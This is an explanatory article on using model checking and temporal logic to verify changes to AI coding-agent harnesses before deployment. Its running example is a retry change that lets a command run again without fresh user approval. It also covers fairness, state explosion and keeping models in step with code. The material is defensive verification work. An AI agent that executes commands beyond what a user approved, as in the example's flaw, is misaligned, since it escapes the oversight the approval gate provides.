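# Checking code changes to AI systems against temporal-logic safety properties before deployment

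## What does it mean to check a code change against a temporal-logic property?

Model checking is a technique for deciding whether a system can ever break a stated rule. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with moves between them and writes the rule in a formal logic. A program called a model checker then searches the possible runs for one that breaks the rule. Temporal logics express rules about order in time, such as "no payment before a login" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Checking a code change against such a rule means determining whether the changed program has a run that breaks it.

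A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a developer's computer. Ordinary software called the agent harness sits between the language model and the computer, and gives the language model its tools, permissions and memory. Suppose the harness runs a command only after a person has approved it. We can describe this harness with four states. In *idle*, nothing is waiting. When the language model requests a command, the harness moves to *pending* and shows the request to the user. If the user refuses, the harness returns to idle. If the user agrees, it moves to *approved*, then to *running*, where the command executes, and then back to idle. Real products work roughly like this. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, records that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's permission to run shell commands or edit files.

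Commands sometimes hang, so a developer now proposes that the harness launch the same command again after a timeout. This adds one move between states, from running back to running. The change looks like routine reliability work, and *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) counts retry logic among the usual components of a harness. The retry is fine if approval covers the command until it succeeds. But if approval covers only one execution, the retry is a second execution that nobody approved, and the first may already have deleted half the files. The team has to choose between these readings, because no tool can, and write its choice down precisely enough for a machine to check.

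### Traces and operators

A trace is one run of the program, written as a sequence of states: idle, pending, approved, running, idle, and so on. Traces are infinite by convention because a harness has no natural last step. If a program halts, its last state repeats forever. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about a single state. "appr" is true only in approved, "exec" only in running, and "pending" and "idle" only in the states with those names. The description omits everything else about the program, including the text of the command. One visit to running represents one launch, however long the command takes.

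Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and temporal operators, which describe what holds at different positions in the trace. Positions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and φ and ψ stand for any two formulas.

| Formula | Usual reading | Holds at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at position i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at some position j ≥ i |
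| G φ | always | φ holds at every position j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds at i, or φ holds at every position j ≥ i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. A program satisfies a formula if all its traces do, so one trace that violates the formula is enough to show that the program doesn't satisfy it. A program may therefore satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. For example, the harness does not satisfy F appr, because the user might refuse every request. It does not satisfy ¬F appr either, because the user might approve one.

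### The approval rule as a formula

The obvious first attempt at "each execution needs a fresh approval" is G(exec → appr). It fails on every run that executes anything, because exec and appr are never true in the same state. Approval comes earlier, so the formula has to reach across states:

¬exec W appr

The formula means "no execution until there has been an approval". It uses weak until (W) because strong until (U) would also require an approval at some point, so a session in which the user refuses everything would count as a violation.

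This formula is still too weak, because it covers only the first execution. After one approval it permits any number of launches, so the harness with the retry passes. The ban has to start again after each execution, which is what G(exec → X(¬exec W appr)) adds. The X is there because the new ban must begin in the state after the execution; without it the formula would forbid the very execution that triggers it. Together:

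(¬exec W appr) ∧ G(exec → X(¬exec W appr))

The original harness satisfies this property because it can enter "running" only from "approved", so an approval separates any two executions. The changed harness allows the trace "idle", "pending", "approved", "running", "running". Exec is true at the first "running", so no execution may follow until there is a new approval, but the next state is another execution, which violates the property. A model checker finds such a trace by automatic search and returns it as a counterexample that the developer can read step by step.

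The formula has a gap because the proposition appr records only that the user approved something, not what they approved. A harness that obtained approval to list a directory and then ran a deletion would pass. Fixing this requires another atomic proposition, such as "the running command is the approved one", and a description of the harness detailed enough to determine whether that proposition is true.

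A second rule concerns getting stuck:

G(pending → F idle)

Another rule is that whenever a request is pending, the harness eventually returns to idle. The original harness satisfies this rule too, partly because of an assumption that the user always answers, since the four-state description has no move that keeps the harness in pending. If an engineer added such a move to allow for users who never answer, the rule would fail. The retry also violates the rule, because it allows a trace in which the harness reaches running and stays there forever. Capping the retries at three would fix this violation but not the violation of the approval rule.

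### Safety, liveness and invariants

The approval rule is a safety property, which states that something will not happen. The return-to-idle rule is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) introduced these names in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, borrowing them from the theory of Petri nets, a notation for concurrent systems. He treated the two kinds of property separately because proving them takes quite different techniques.

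Lamport (2024) recounts in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he replaced the informal definition of safety with a rigorous one in 1984, and that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite opening part that no continuation can make satisfy the property. The five states ending in "running, running" are such a part, because the unapproved execution has happened whatever the harness does afterwards. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening part can be continued in a way that satisfies it. However long the harness has been retrying, it might still return to idle, so no finite recording can prove that G(pending → F idle) has failed. Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property of individual runs is the conjunction of a safety property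 and a liveness property.

Liveness properties are weaker than they sound because "eventually" sets no deadline. "The harness returns to idle within ten steps" is a safety property, because a run that has not returned to idle after ten steps has violated it.

The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition on single states that must hold in every reachable state. In LTL it has the form G p, where p contains no temporal operators. Lamport's 1977 example was a message buffer with room for b messages, where the number of messages n must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The approval rule is not an invariant of the four-state harness, because we can't tell from the running state alone whether this is the approved execution or the retry.

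The use of temporal logic for such rules goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Pnueli sorted specifications by how many moments in time they mention. A specification that mentions one moment is an invariance, a condition that holds throughout. One that mentions two is what he called an eventuality, which requires that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. His example was an operating system that grants every incoming request, written G(p → Fq), which has the same shape as the return-to-idle rule. The paper's logic had only the operators F and G. Pnueli noted that some useful rules need more, such as a rule that a later request must not overtake an earlier one, but he did not pursue them. The approval rule also needs more operators, W and X, which later versions of the logic supply.

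### TLA+ invariants, assertions and contracts

Much practical checking doesn't use LTL formulas. One alternative is TLA+, a specification language designed by Lamport. He describes its underlying logic as a simple extension of Pnueli's in which one formula describes a whole state machine: its initial states, the steps it may take, and, in a few lines, which steps must eventually happen. TLA+ also has "always" and "eventually", but a typical check concerns an invariant.

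That restricts the engineer less than it might seem, because extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, as Lamport asserted in 1977. For the approval rule, the engineer can add a true-or-false variable called fresh. It starts false, becomes true when the harness enters approved, and becomes false again when a launch ends, whether the next step is idle or a retry. The rule is now G(exec → fresh), a condition on single states. On the second visit to running, exec is true and fresh is false, so the invariant fails.

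In TLA+ the extra variable is necessary because the language always permits stuttering steps, which change no variable. In the four-state description, a retry starts and ends in running, so it would look identical to a stuttering step. The variable fresh changes at the retry, which distinguishes the two. Stuttering is also why an engineer cannot reuse the LTL formula unchanged, because its X operator would count a harmless stuttering step in running as a second execution.

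Assertions and function contracts are invariants attached to places in the code. An assertion is a condition p that must be true whenever execution reaches a given line, so it has the form G(at this line → p). Pnueli used this form to express that a program never divides by zero. A function contract has a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition must be true if the function returns. Lamport's retrospective shows how to write a contract as an invariant, using a variable to record whether the precondition was true at the start.

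None of these forms can check the order of events unless a variable stores the relevant history. A contract on the launch function would catch the retry if it required an unspent approval, but not if it required only a well-formed command. Neither an assertion nor a contract of this kind can express the return-to-idle rule, because that rule is a liveness property. A successful check of invariants or contracts is therefore evidence about safety properties, and about ordering rules only to the extent that variables record the relevant history.

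### What counts as an AI system's code

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents. They define an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is everything else in the agent. They found the same seven subsystems in all eleven. One handles safety and permissions, determining what runs, what requires asking the user and what the agent may never do. This subsystem varies greatly in size. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, it consists of limits on cost and steps. In OpenAI's Codex, it combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and isolation by the operating system.

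Here, code includes the harness, its permission layer, the wrappers that turn the language model's tool calls into real operations, and the scripts that train and deploy the system. Deployment scripts have ordering rules of the same form as the approval rule, such as "no release until the evaluation has passed", which is written ¬release W passed. This software can be checked because people wrote its decisions down as explicit rules. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls the part around the language model a deterministic control plane, whose components include a permission enforcer, a state machine and failure recovery. Given the same inputs and the same policy, the control plane reaches the same decision every time.

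Model weights are not code in this sense, because they are numbers produced by training and nobody can point to the place in them where "pending" turns into "approved". The check does not need them, because the system model, which describes the harness, assumes that the language model may request any command at any time. A pass therefore holds whatever the language model requests, and it still holds after the weights change, provided that no command can alter the harness. However, the result does not show whether a command is wise. The check would treat Codex's approval reviewer the same way, so it could establish that a verdict comes before every launch but not that the verdict is right.

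Model checking has to treat prompts the same way as the weights. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. A prompt that tells the language model to ask before running commands doesn't prevent the harness from running them without asking, so a model checker has to assume that the language model may ignore the prompt.

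### How this differs from tests and code review

A test runs the program along a few chosen traces, and a reviewer reads the change and tries to imagine others. A model checker covers every trace of the system model, a simplified description of the program that may be wrong. In the running example, the obvious unit test for the retry would make a command hang, confirm that the harness launches it again, and pass.

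Ordering mistakes of this kind do reach users. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints from spring 2026 to three changes. One, shipped on 26 March, was meant to clear the language model's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the harness clear it on every turn for the rest of the session. With "clear" for the clearing and "stale" for the return from a long idle period, the intended behaviour includes a rule of the same form as the approval rule:

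(¬clear W stale) ∧ G(clear → X(¬clear W stale))

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, "automated verification" and use by Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took more than a week. The other two changes, a lower default for reasoning effort and a system prompt instruction to give shorter answers, broke no rule about the order of events, so a temporal formula would not have helped with them.

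A model checker would not necessarily have stopped the March bug. Anthropic does not explain what its automated verification consisted of and does not mention model checking. To catch the bug with a model checker, someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand and make sure the system model included the flag that stayed set. Better review might also have been enough. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant repositories available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

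## How does a model checker decide whether the changed program can break the property?

Even the four-state harness has infinitely many traces, because the user can refuse and approve requests in any pattern for as long as the session lasts. A model checker cannot check them one by one, so it converts the question about traces into a question about a finite graph, which an ordinary graph search can answer.

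Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, based this conversion on automata. An automaton is a small abstract machine that reads a trace one state at a time and either accepts or rejects it. For any temporal formula, we can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying that formula. The check then has five steps:

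1. Negate the property, so that the formula describes the traces that break the rule.
2. Translate the negated formula into an automaton.
3. Combine the automaton with the system model, so that the automaton reads each state as the program enters it.
4. Search the combination for a run that the automaton accepts.
5. If there is one, return it as a counterexample. If there is none, the system model satisfies the property.

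Negating the formula avoids having to convert an automaton into one that accepts the opposite set of traces, which takes a lot of computation. We would need that conversion if we built an automaton for the property itself and checked that it accepts every trace of the program. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, points out that the straightforward conversion would make the automaton doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas putting "not" in front of the formula takes almost no work. Holzmann (1997) adds a practical reason in *The Model Checker SPIN*, which describes a widely used tool for checking concurrent software. The combination contains only what the program and the violations have in common, and for a correct program that may be very little.

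*Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, by Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues, explains that the tool can also generate the combined states during the search, instead of building the whole combination first, and stop at the first violation.

### From formula to automaton

This method uses Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences and have finitely many states, some marked as accepting. A Büchi automaton may have several moves for the same input, so one trace can produce several runs. A trace has no last state to inspect, so the automaton accepts it if at least one run passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

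The translation splits each temporal operator into what must hold now and what must hold later. For example, φ U ψ holds at a position if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position. Each state of the automaton stands for a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The splitting alone would allow a run to postpone ψ forever by taking the second option every time. The choice of accepting states prevents this, because such a run never reaches one.

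Take the return-to-idle rule, G(pending → F idle). Its negation is

F(pending ∧ G ¬idle)

or "at some point a request is pending and the harness is never idle again". Two automaton states are enough for this, which we can call *waiting* and *committed*. In waiting, the automaton can read anything and stay where it is. When it reads pending, it may move to committed instead. In committed it can read any state except idle, and if idle comes, the run ends without accepting. Only committed is an accepting state.

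The automaton needs the choice when it reads `pending` because a trace may contain many requests of which only the last gets stuck, and whether a request gets stuck depends on what comes later in the trace. The automaton accepts the trace if any of the choices leads to an accepting run.

### The approval rule: searching for one bad state

The approval rule is a safety property, and every violation of a safety property appears in a finite opening part of the trace, which Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a "bad prefix". An automaton for finite sequences can therefore recognise a violation of the rule, so the tool doesn't need the methods for infinite traces. It only has to determine whether the program can produce a bad prefix.

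For the approval rule, this automaton is a monitor with three states. It reads the states of the system model during the check, unlike a runtime monitor, which checks a real execution.

| Monitor state | On reading approved | On reading running | On reading idle or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unspent approval | Approval in hand | Violated | No change |
| Approval in hand | No change | No unspent approval | No change |
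| Violated | No change | No change | No change |

A combined state is a harness state together with the monitor's state after reading it. Four harness states and three monitor states make twelve possible pairs. The search starts from idle with no unspent approval and follows every move:

- idle, no unspent approval
- pending, no unspent approval
- approved, approval in hand
- running, no unspent approval

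From running, the original harness can only return to idle with no unspent approval, a pair the search has already visited. A refusal leads from pending to the same pair. The search therefore ends after four pairs, none of them violated. The property holds for traces of any length, because the harness and monitor never leave these four pairs.

In the changed harness, the running state has a second move, back to itself. The monitor has no unspent approval at that point, so reading "running" again takes it to the violated state. The search can stop at this fifth combined state, and the path to it is the counterexample: idle, pending, approved, running, running.

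An engineer who adds the variable *fresh* to a TLA+ specification is building much the same monitor by hand that Kupferman and Vardi show how to build automatically from a formula. The size of a monitor that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But catching one bad prefix of each violating trace is enough, and for natural formulas a monitor that does this is as easy to build as the ordinary automaton. The exceptions are what they call pathologically safe formulas, which express a safety property in a needlessly complicated way. They don't expect such formulas to be common.

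### The return-to-idle rule: searching for a loop

Reaching an accepting state is not enough to show that a program breaks a liveness property. The original harness satisfies the return-to-idle rule, yet when we combine it with the automaton for the negated rule, the search reaches three accepting pairs. It reaches seven pairs in total, each made up of a harness state and an automaton state. Waiting occurs with all four harness states, and committed, which is accepting, occurs with pending, approved and running.

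The changed harness reaches the same seven pairs, but the retry adds a move from running to running, which lets the pair "running, committed" repeat forever. In the original harness, the only move from that pair leads to idle, where the run ends. So the tool has to check whether an accepting state lies on a loop.

Searching for loops is enough because the graph is finite. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit at least one of them twice, and the path between those two visits is a loop. Conversely, a program that can reach such a loop can repeat it forever.

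Courcoubetis and colleagues describe an efficient way to find an accepting state that can lead back to itself, called nested depth-first search. A depth-first search follows a path as far as it can, then backs up and tries the alternatives. The first search looks for accepting states. Just before it backs out of one, a second search starts there and looks for a way back to that state. All the second searches share one record of visited states, so none repeats the work of an earlier one. They prove that this sharing is safe if the second searches start in the order in which the first search finishes with the accepting states. Together, the first and second searches visit each combined state at most twice.

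In the changed harness, the first accepting pair to reach this stage is "running, committed". The second search immediately finds that this pair leads back to itself. Together, the paths of the two searches form the counterexample: idle, pending, approved, then running repeated forever.

Holzmann reports that checking a simple liveness property takes about twice as long as checking a safety property, with no noticeable increase in memory. His paper includes an algorithm by which processes arranged in a ring elect a leader. Checking the assertion that there is never more than one leader involved 108 reachable states, compared with 202 for the LTL property that the ring eventually has exactly one leader and keeps it.

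### Fairness

Whether the endless retry counts as a fault depends on what we assume about the command. A fairness assumption excludes traces in which something remains possible forever but never happens. SPIN has an option for weak fairness, which Holzmann describes as a guarantee that a process will, within finite time, execute a transition that stays enabled forever. In the changed harness, the move from running to idle is available at every retry. If we make the same assumption about that move, the trace that retries forever no longer counts. We can also write an assumption of this kind into the formula:

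GF ¬exec → G(pending → F idle)

GF ¬exec means that after every point in the trace, there is a later point where the harness is outside the running state. The changed harness satisfies this formula, so the return-to-idle fault disappears.

This assumption is reasonable for a scheduler that gives each process a turn, but it may be false here. It implies that every command finishes if the harness retries it often enough, which is wrong for a command that contacts a server that no longer exists. Someone who adds the assumption to get rid of a counterexample has excluded the case the rule was meant to catch. The assumption makes no difference to the approval rule, because the harness could return to idle after the second launch and behave fairly from then on, and the unapproved execution would still have happened.

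In other systems, the fairness assumption makes the result useful. Holzmann describes two processes, a client and a server, where the client sleeps until the server wakes it. The designer had discovered that the client could sometimes sleep forever and had proposed a fix. He asked whether a tool could have found the original fault and whether the fix was right. In a fraction of a second, SPIN's built-in search for loops without progress, run under weak fairness, found the fault and showed that the fix did not work. Without fairness, a trace in which the server never gets a turn would also count as a failure, and such traces are no help in judging the code. The system model had no more than 300 reachable states, yet Holzmann judged the fault subtle enough to stump experienced designers for weeks.

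Fairness conditions require more computation. Courcoubetis and colleagues handle k conditions by searching k linked copies of the graph, so ten conditions make the graph ten times as large.

### Cost and state explosion

Vardi gives the time for the whole check as

O(|P| · 2^O(|φ|))

where |P| is the size of the system model and |φ| is the length of the formula. Doubling the size of the system model doubles the time, while lengthening the formula can multiply it. In practice the formula is seldom the difficulty, since people write short ones. Holzmann observes that meaningful LTL properties rarely have more than two or three temporal operators. The approval rule has four, and its monitor still needs only three states.

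The difficulty is that the system model grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system, which is called state explosion. If a service runs ten independent copies of the four-state harness, each state of the service records where all ten are, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 states. With twenty copies, there are about 1.1 trillion. Data also causes state explosion, since one 32-bit counter can multiply the number of states by 4.3 billion.

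Exponential growth in the number of states affects even small designs. One of Holzmann's examples is a standard protocol for sending numbered messages, which takes about 50 lines in SPIN's input language. An uncompressed run explored over two million states. He estimated that, even with all the reductions switched on, the largest range of sequence numbers he could check was between five and seven. Computers have far more memory now, but each added copy of the harness multiplies the number of states by four, so a thousand times more memory allows only five more copies (4^5 = 1,024).

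### Making the search smaller

Much of the explosion comes from the different orders in which independent events can happen. If one copy of the harness receives a request while another finishes a command, the order usually doesn't matter. Partial-order reduction, which SPIN uses, explores one representative order instead of all of them. In the leader-election example, this turned exponential growth into linear growth, which Holzmann calls a best case. More typically, it reduces memory and time by between 10 and 90 percent. The method works only if the skipped orders would give the same result for the property as the order explored. In general, it also requires that repeating a state doesn't affect whether the formula holds. The approval formula doesn't meet this requirement because it uses the X operator, so an engineer who wants this reduction would need to restate the rule with the variable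 *fresh*, as in TLA+.

TLC, the usual checker for TLA+, also enumerates states explicitly. *Applications and Limitations of the SPIN model checker* (Radziwiłowicz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, lists it as a tool that uses symmetry reduction. This treats states as the same if they differ only in which of several identical components is doing what. For the ten harnesses, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 286 cases instead of 1,048,576. This reduction is lost if the harnesses are no longer interchangeable, for instance if each has its own user with different permissions.

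SPIN can also save memory with bit-state hashing, which stores only two bits per visited state, at positions calculated from the state's contents. Holzmann found that this covered nearly all of the roughly 427,000 states of a data transfer protocol with 1 percent of the memory of a full search. But if two states share the same positions, SPIN wrongly treats the second as already visited and skips it, so the search can miss violations, although it never reports a false one. Courcoubetis and colleagues therefore regard their own algorithm, when used with this hashing, as a systematic debugging tool rather than a verification tool.

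Symbolic model checkers such as nuXmv represent a whole set of states by a logical formula instead of listing each state, and calculate in one operation all the states that the program can reach from that set in one step. If two bits encode the state of each harness, twenty bits describe the ten copies, and the formula "true" represents all 1,048,576 states. Less regular sets can need enormous formulas, though, and the size of binary decision diagrams, the classic representation, can depend heavily on the order of the variables. An engineer therefore cannot easily predict whether a symbolic check will finish. Liveness properties are also harder to check symbolically. Kupferman and Vardi note that a symbolic search for loops requires a nested calculation that is often infeasible, while safety properties need only a simple reachability calculation.

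Another approach, abstraction with refinement, leaves out details and adds them back only if they matter. Suppose the new retry code runs only when a configuration flag is on, and the harness always sets the flag to off. A system model without the flag allows the retry, so the tool finds the familiar counterexample. Replaying this trace against the detailed description shows that the second launch cannot happen. The tool then adds the flag to the system model and repeats the search, and this time the property holds. A pass on the simplified version carries over to the detailed one only if the simplified version allows at least everything the detailed one can do. The process may never end, because each false counterexample may add another detail. Holzmann's *Software Model Checking* describes systematic abstraction as one of two ways to connect a system model to real code.

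### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking checks only executions of up to a chosen number of steps, k. The tool writes a logical formula stating that s₀ is an initial state, that each later state follows from the one before it, and that at least one of the states s₀ to sₖ violates the property. A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe a counterexample. If no such values exist, no execution within the bound violates the property. *Büchi, Lindenbaum, Tarski* presents this method for assertions, with one formula for the bounded executions and another for the errors.

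In the changed harness, three transitions lead from idle through pending and approved to running. The first launch is legitimate, so the check passes when the bound is three. The fourth transition is the retry, so the check finds the violation once the bound is raised to four.

The original harness also passes with a bound of three, and that result happens to be complete because all its combined states lie within three transitions of the start. In the changed harness, the fifth combined state lies one transition beyond that bound. The two passes look the same, so the team would need a separate argument that longer runs reach no new combined states before treating either as a proof.

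Solvers can handle detailed code that has too many states to search individually. CBMC, for example, applies this solver-based method directly to C programs, usually to check assertions rather than LTL formulas. In benchmarks, Radziwiłowicz found that SPIN outperformed CBMC on parallel algorithms, while CBMC was the better choice for sequential programs. SPIN also outperformed TLC on concurrent algorithms. These results come from one student project on artificial examples, so they are weak grounds for choosing a tool. Still, we would expect the split between CBMC and SPIN, because they were built for different kinds of program.

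### Why "unknown" is a normal verdict

Everything so far has assumed a finite system model. For programs in general, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no tool can always terminate with the right answer. If a tool could do this for the approval rule, it could also solve the halting problem. Given any program Q that launches no commands itself, one could write a harness that runs Q and then launches a command without approval. This harness breaks the rule if and only if Q halts, so the tool would determine whether Q halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every Q.

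SPIN avoids undecidability by requiring every variable to have a fixed range and every message channel a fixed capacity. These limits ensure that the search ends, given enough memory and time. Holzmann describes the limits of memory and running time as an often neglected issue in formal verification. The finite memory of a real computer is little help for checking unrestricted programs, since one gigabyte has 2 to the power of eight billion possible contents.

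A model checker can look for violations of a safety property by trying all runs of one step, then all runs of two steps, and so on. This search will eventually find a violation if the program has one. Otherwise, it may continue forever, and the developer cannot tell whether a violation is one step away or doesn't exist. Proving that an unbounded program is safe requires more than this search, such as an invariant that every step preserves, and the tool may fail to find one.

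A practical checker can return three verdicts: the property holds, the property fails (with a counterexample), or unknown. "Unknown" can mean that memory or time ran out, or that refinement kept producing false counterexamples. A pass from a bounded check also counts as unknown unless someone has shown that the bound is large enough. An unknown verdict is not evidence that the change is wrong, but a deployment gate must still allow or block the change. If it allows unknown verdicts, a harmful change can pass merely because it is too complicated to check. Blocking them also stops sound changes until a developer simplifies the code, narrows the property or supplies a better abstraction.

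## How is the checked model kept in step with the code?

A model checker's result applies to the system model it searched, and the deployed code may differ from that system model. *Yet more code conformance checking* (Maric, 2025) describes an example from the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform. Maric's team used TLA+ to find a bug in a Bitcoin-backed token that could have cost millions. They fixed the bug, checked the system model successfully and went through it with the lead engineer. A couple of weeks later, someone adding a feature accidentally put a variant of the bug back into the code. The TLA+ check could not reveal this because it covered the system model, not the code. A manual security review caught the mistake at the last minute.

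This kind of mismatch is called drift. Holzmann points out that building an accurate abstraction of one version by hand can take weeks, while a team may change the software every day, so drift is hard to avoid just by being careful. Engineers have tried three remedies. They can use a tool to extract a new system model from each version of the source code. They can run a model checker directly on the source code. Or they can keep a hand-written system model and test whether it allows the traces they record from the real program, which is called trace validation.

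### Extracting the system model from the source

The closest precedent for checking successive code changes against LTL properties is FeaVer, a Bell Labs system described in *Automating Software Feature Verification* (Holzmann and Smith, 2000). FeaVer checked much of the call-processing software of PathStar, a telephone switch made by Lucent. It kept a database of the switch's required features with the latest result for each, and displayed violations as message charts or traces through the source code. According to Holzmann's *Logic Verification of ANSI-C code with SPIN*, the team extracted the model from the code again and repeated the checks every few days for 18 months.

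The extractor first parses the program and keeps its control flow, meaning its branches, loops and calls. It then looks up each statement and condition in an abstraction table, which determines how that piece of code appears in the system model. Finally, it removes branches that no longer make a difference. For the agent harness with the approval rule, part of the table might look like this:

| Source code | Treatment | Effect in the system model |
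|---|---|---|
| `state = APPROVED` | Keep | The same change of state |
| `write_log(cmd)` | Hide | None |
| `if (server_busy())` | Allow both outcomes | The search explores both branches |
| `timer = 60` | Replace by `timer_on = true` | Only whether the timer is running |

The PathStar team treated timers in this way, because their properties depended only on whether a timer was running.

Extraction takes a fraction of a second. A retry that assigns the harness's state directly would appear in the next system model without anyone adding it. People still have to maintain the table and a description of the program's environment. PathStar's table had 478 entries. It kept about 60 percent of the code unchanged, hid 30 percent or reduced it to printed text, and gave the other 10 percent a different meaning. About a quarter of the system model was handwritten, mostly assumptions about what telephone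 subscribers and neighbouring switches might do. For the agent harness, the handwritten part would describe the user and the language model.

Whether a pass carries over to the code depends on the table. Allowing both outcomes of a condition is safe because it only adds traces, but hiding a statement can remove the trace that breaks the rule. The extractor catches some mistakes by checking that, if the table hides a variable, it also hides everything that depends on that variable. But Holzmann concedes that for many fragments of C, nobody can formally prove the abstraction sound.

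The default treatments matter most when code changes. Holzmann's extractor hides function calls that it has no obvious translation for, or reduces them to printed text. Suppose the developer wrote the retry as a call to a new function, `relaunch(cmd)`. The extracted system model might then omit the second execution and so pass the approval rule. Someone therefore has to review every new statement that received a default treatment, though this is much less work than rebuilding the system model.

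Extraction suits programs that mainly make control decisions. In two small trials, Holzmann had to write only 4 percent of the system model by hand for a communications protocol, but 73 percent for a sorting routine. A permission layer is more like the protocol. The evidence that extraction finds important faults is weaker than the evidence that a team can keep it running. Holzmann calls the PathStar checks thorough and efficient, but his paper gives no count of the defects they found. *Software Model Checking in Practice* (2002) also notes that several such studies, including one that used FeaVer, covered only small programs, each a few thousand lines at most.

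### Checking the source directly

If the model checker reads the source code, there is no separate system model that can drift from it. This was not yet routine in 2019, when *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry* cited Peter O'Hearn, who had described Facebook's code analyser Infer, as calling model checking in a continuous process an open challenge. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reported that Amazon Web Services was doing this with CBMC, the bounded model checker for C.

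Amazon's engineers write "unit proofs", which look like unit tests. A unit proof creates inputs without fixing their values, assumes the function's preconditions, calls the function and asserts the postconditions. CBMC searches for any input that makes an assertion fail. In 24 weeks, one engineer and two interns covered 171 functions of a basic C library. They found 83 issues, 57 of them possible uses of a null pointer, and rated two of the 83 as high severity. They sent the library's developers a fix with each report, and the developers merged every fix, half of them within five days.

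The unit proofs are in the same repository as the code, so a developer who renames a function also has to repair its proof. Amazon's continuous integration system, which tests each proposed change automatically, runs all the proofs in the repository. Tuttle's *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* reports more than 800 proofs in over 18 projects across three Amazon teams, with up to 6,000 proof runs a day.

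These proofs use assertions and function contracts, mostly about memory safety, and no temporal logic. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that temporal properties are difficult to express in ordinary C. They accepted this limitation because developers could read the contracts and began writing their own, with 89 written by the time the project reached its target. Their tools could not handle concurrent code.

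To check the approval rule this way, an engineer could add the variable *fresh* to the harness, assert that it is true at every launch, and write a unit proof that feeds the harness arbitrary events. But the harness's main loop never ends, and CBMC unrolls a loop only a fixed number of times. Amazon's team switched on an extra check, the unwinding assertion, which fails if the loop could run for longer. This check can pass for a loop over a short array, in which case the result covers every execution, but it always fails for an endless loop.

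The engineer can avoid the bound by checking a single iteration from an arbitrary state. She assumes that a condition holds before the iteration and checks that it still holds afterwards. If the condition is true at the start and every iteration preserves it, it always holds. But "exec → fresh" is too weak for this, even with the original harness. The arbitrary state might be "approved" with *fresh* false, which no real run can reach, and the next step would then launch a command without a fresh approval. Adding "appr → fresh" to the condition rules out that state. The original harness then passes, and the version with the retry still fails.

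Such loop invariants are rare. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 proofs from 24 open-source projects that used CBMC or Kani, a similar tool for Rust. Only three projects contained any loop invariants. More than half of the proofs set explicit loop bounds, and the largest bound was typically two. All the projects used unwinding assertions, so a small bound may be enough for a small function.

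Even when the code is checked directly, the assumptions in the proofs can drift from it. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 proofs. One proof was meant to cover the addresses for which an operation does not crash, but a faulty "or" condition excluded every address, so the proof passed without checking anything. Amazon's engineers reduce this risk by turning the contracts into ordinary assertions that also run during tests. Doing so exposed inconsistent test cases in another Amazon library. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), an outside study of Amazon's proofs, adapted 146 of them for a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs.

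### Testing a hand-written system model against real traces

When a hand-written system model passes a check, the result applies to the program only if the system model allows every trace the program can produce. Trace validation tests this condition on a sample of traces. Engineers log the program's states during a run, translate the log into the terms of the system model and use a model checker to determine whether the system model allows it.

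*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) looks back on two experiments that Davis and his colleagues ran at the database company in 2020. The first concerned the MongoDB server, which normally keeps copies of the data on three machines. Engineers had already written a TLA+ specification of how the machines learn which writes a majority of them have copied. They had checked it for a safety property, that a committed write is never lost, and a liveness property, that every machine eventually learns of the newest committed write. Davis and Judah Schvimer logged the state of all three machines during about 300 existing tests and a randomised test, then merged the logs and used TLC to compare them with the specification.

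The traces never matched the specification. Each server runs many threads at once, and just finding a way to record a consistent snapshot of its state took a month. The specification was also simpler than the code. It treated the old leader stepping down and the new one taking over as one step, but in the real system the old leader steps down first. Davis and Schvimer tried and failed to hide this difference in the script that translated the logs. They gave up after ten weeks, partly because they would have had to repeat most of the work for every further specification.

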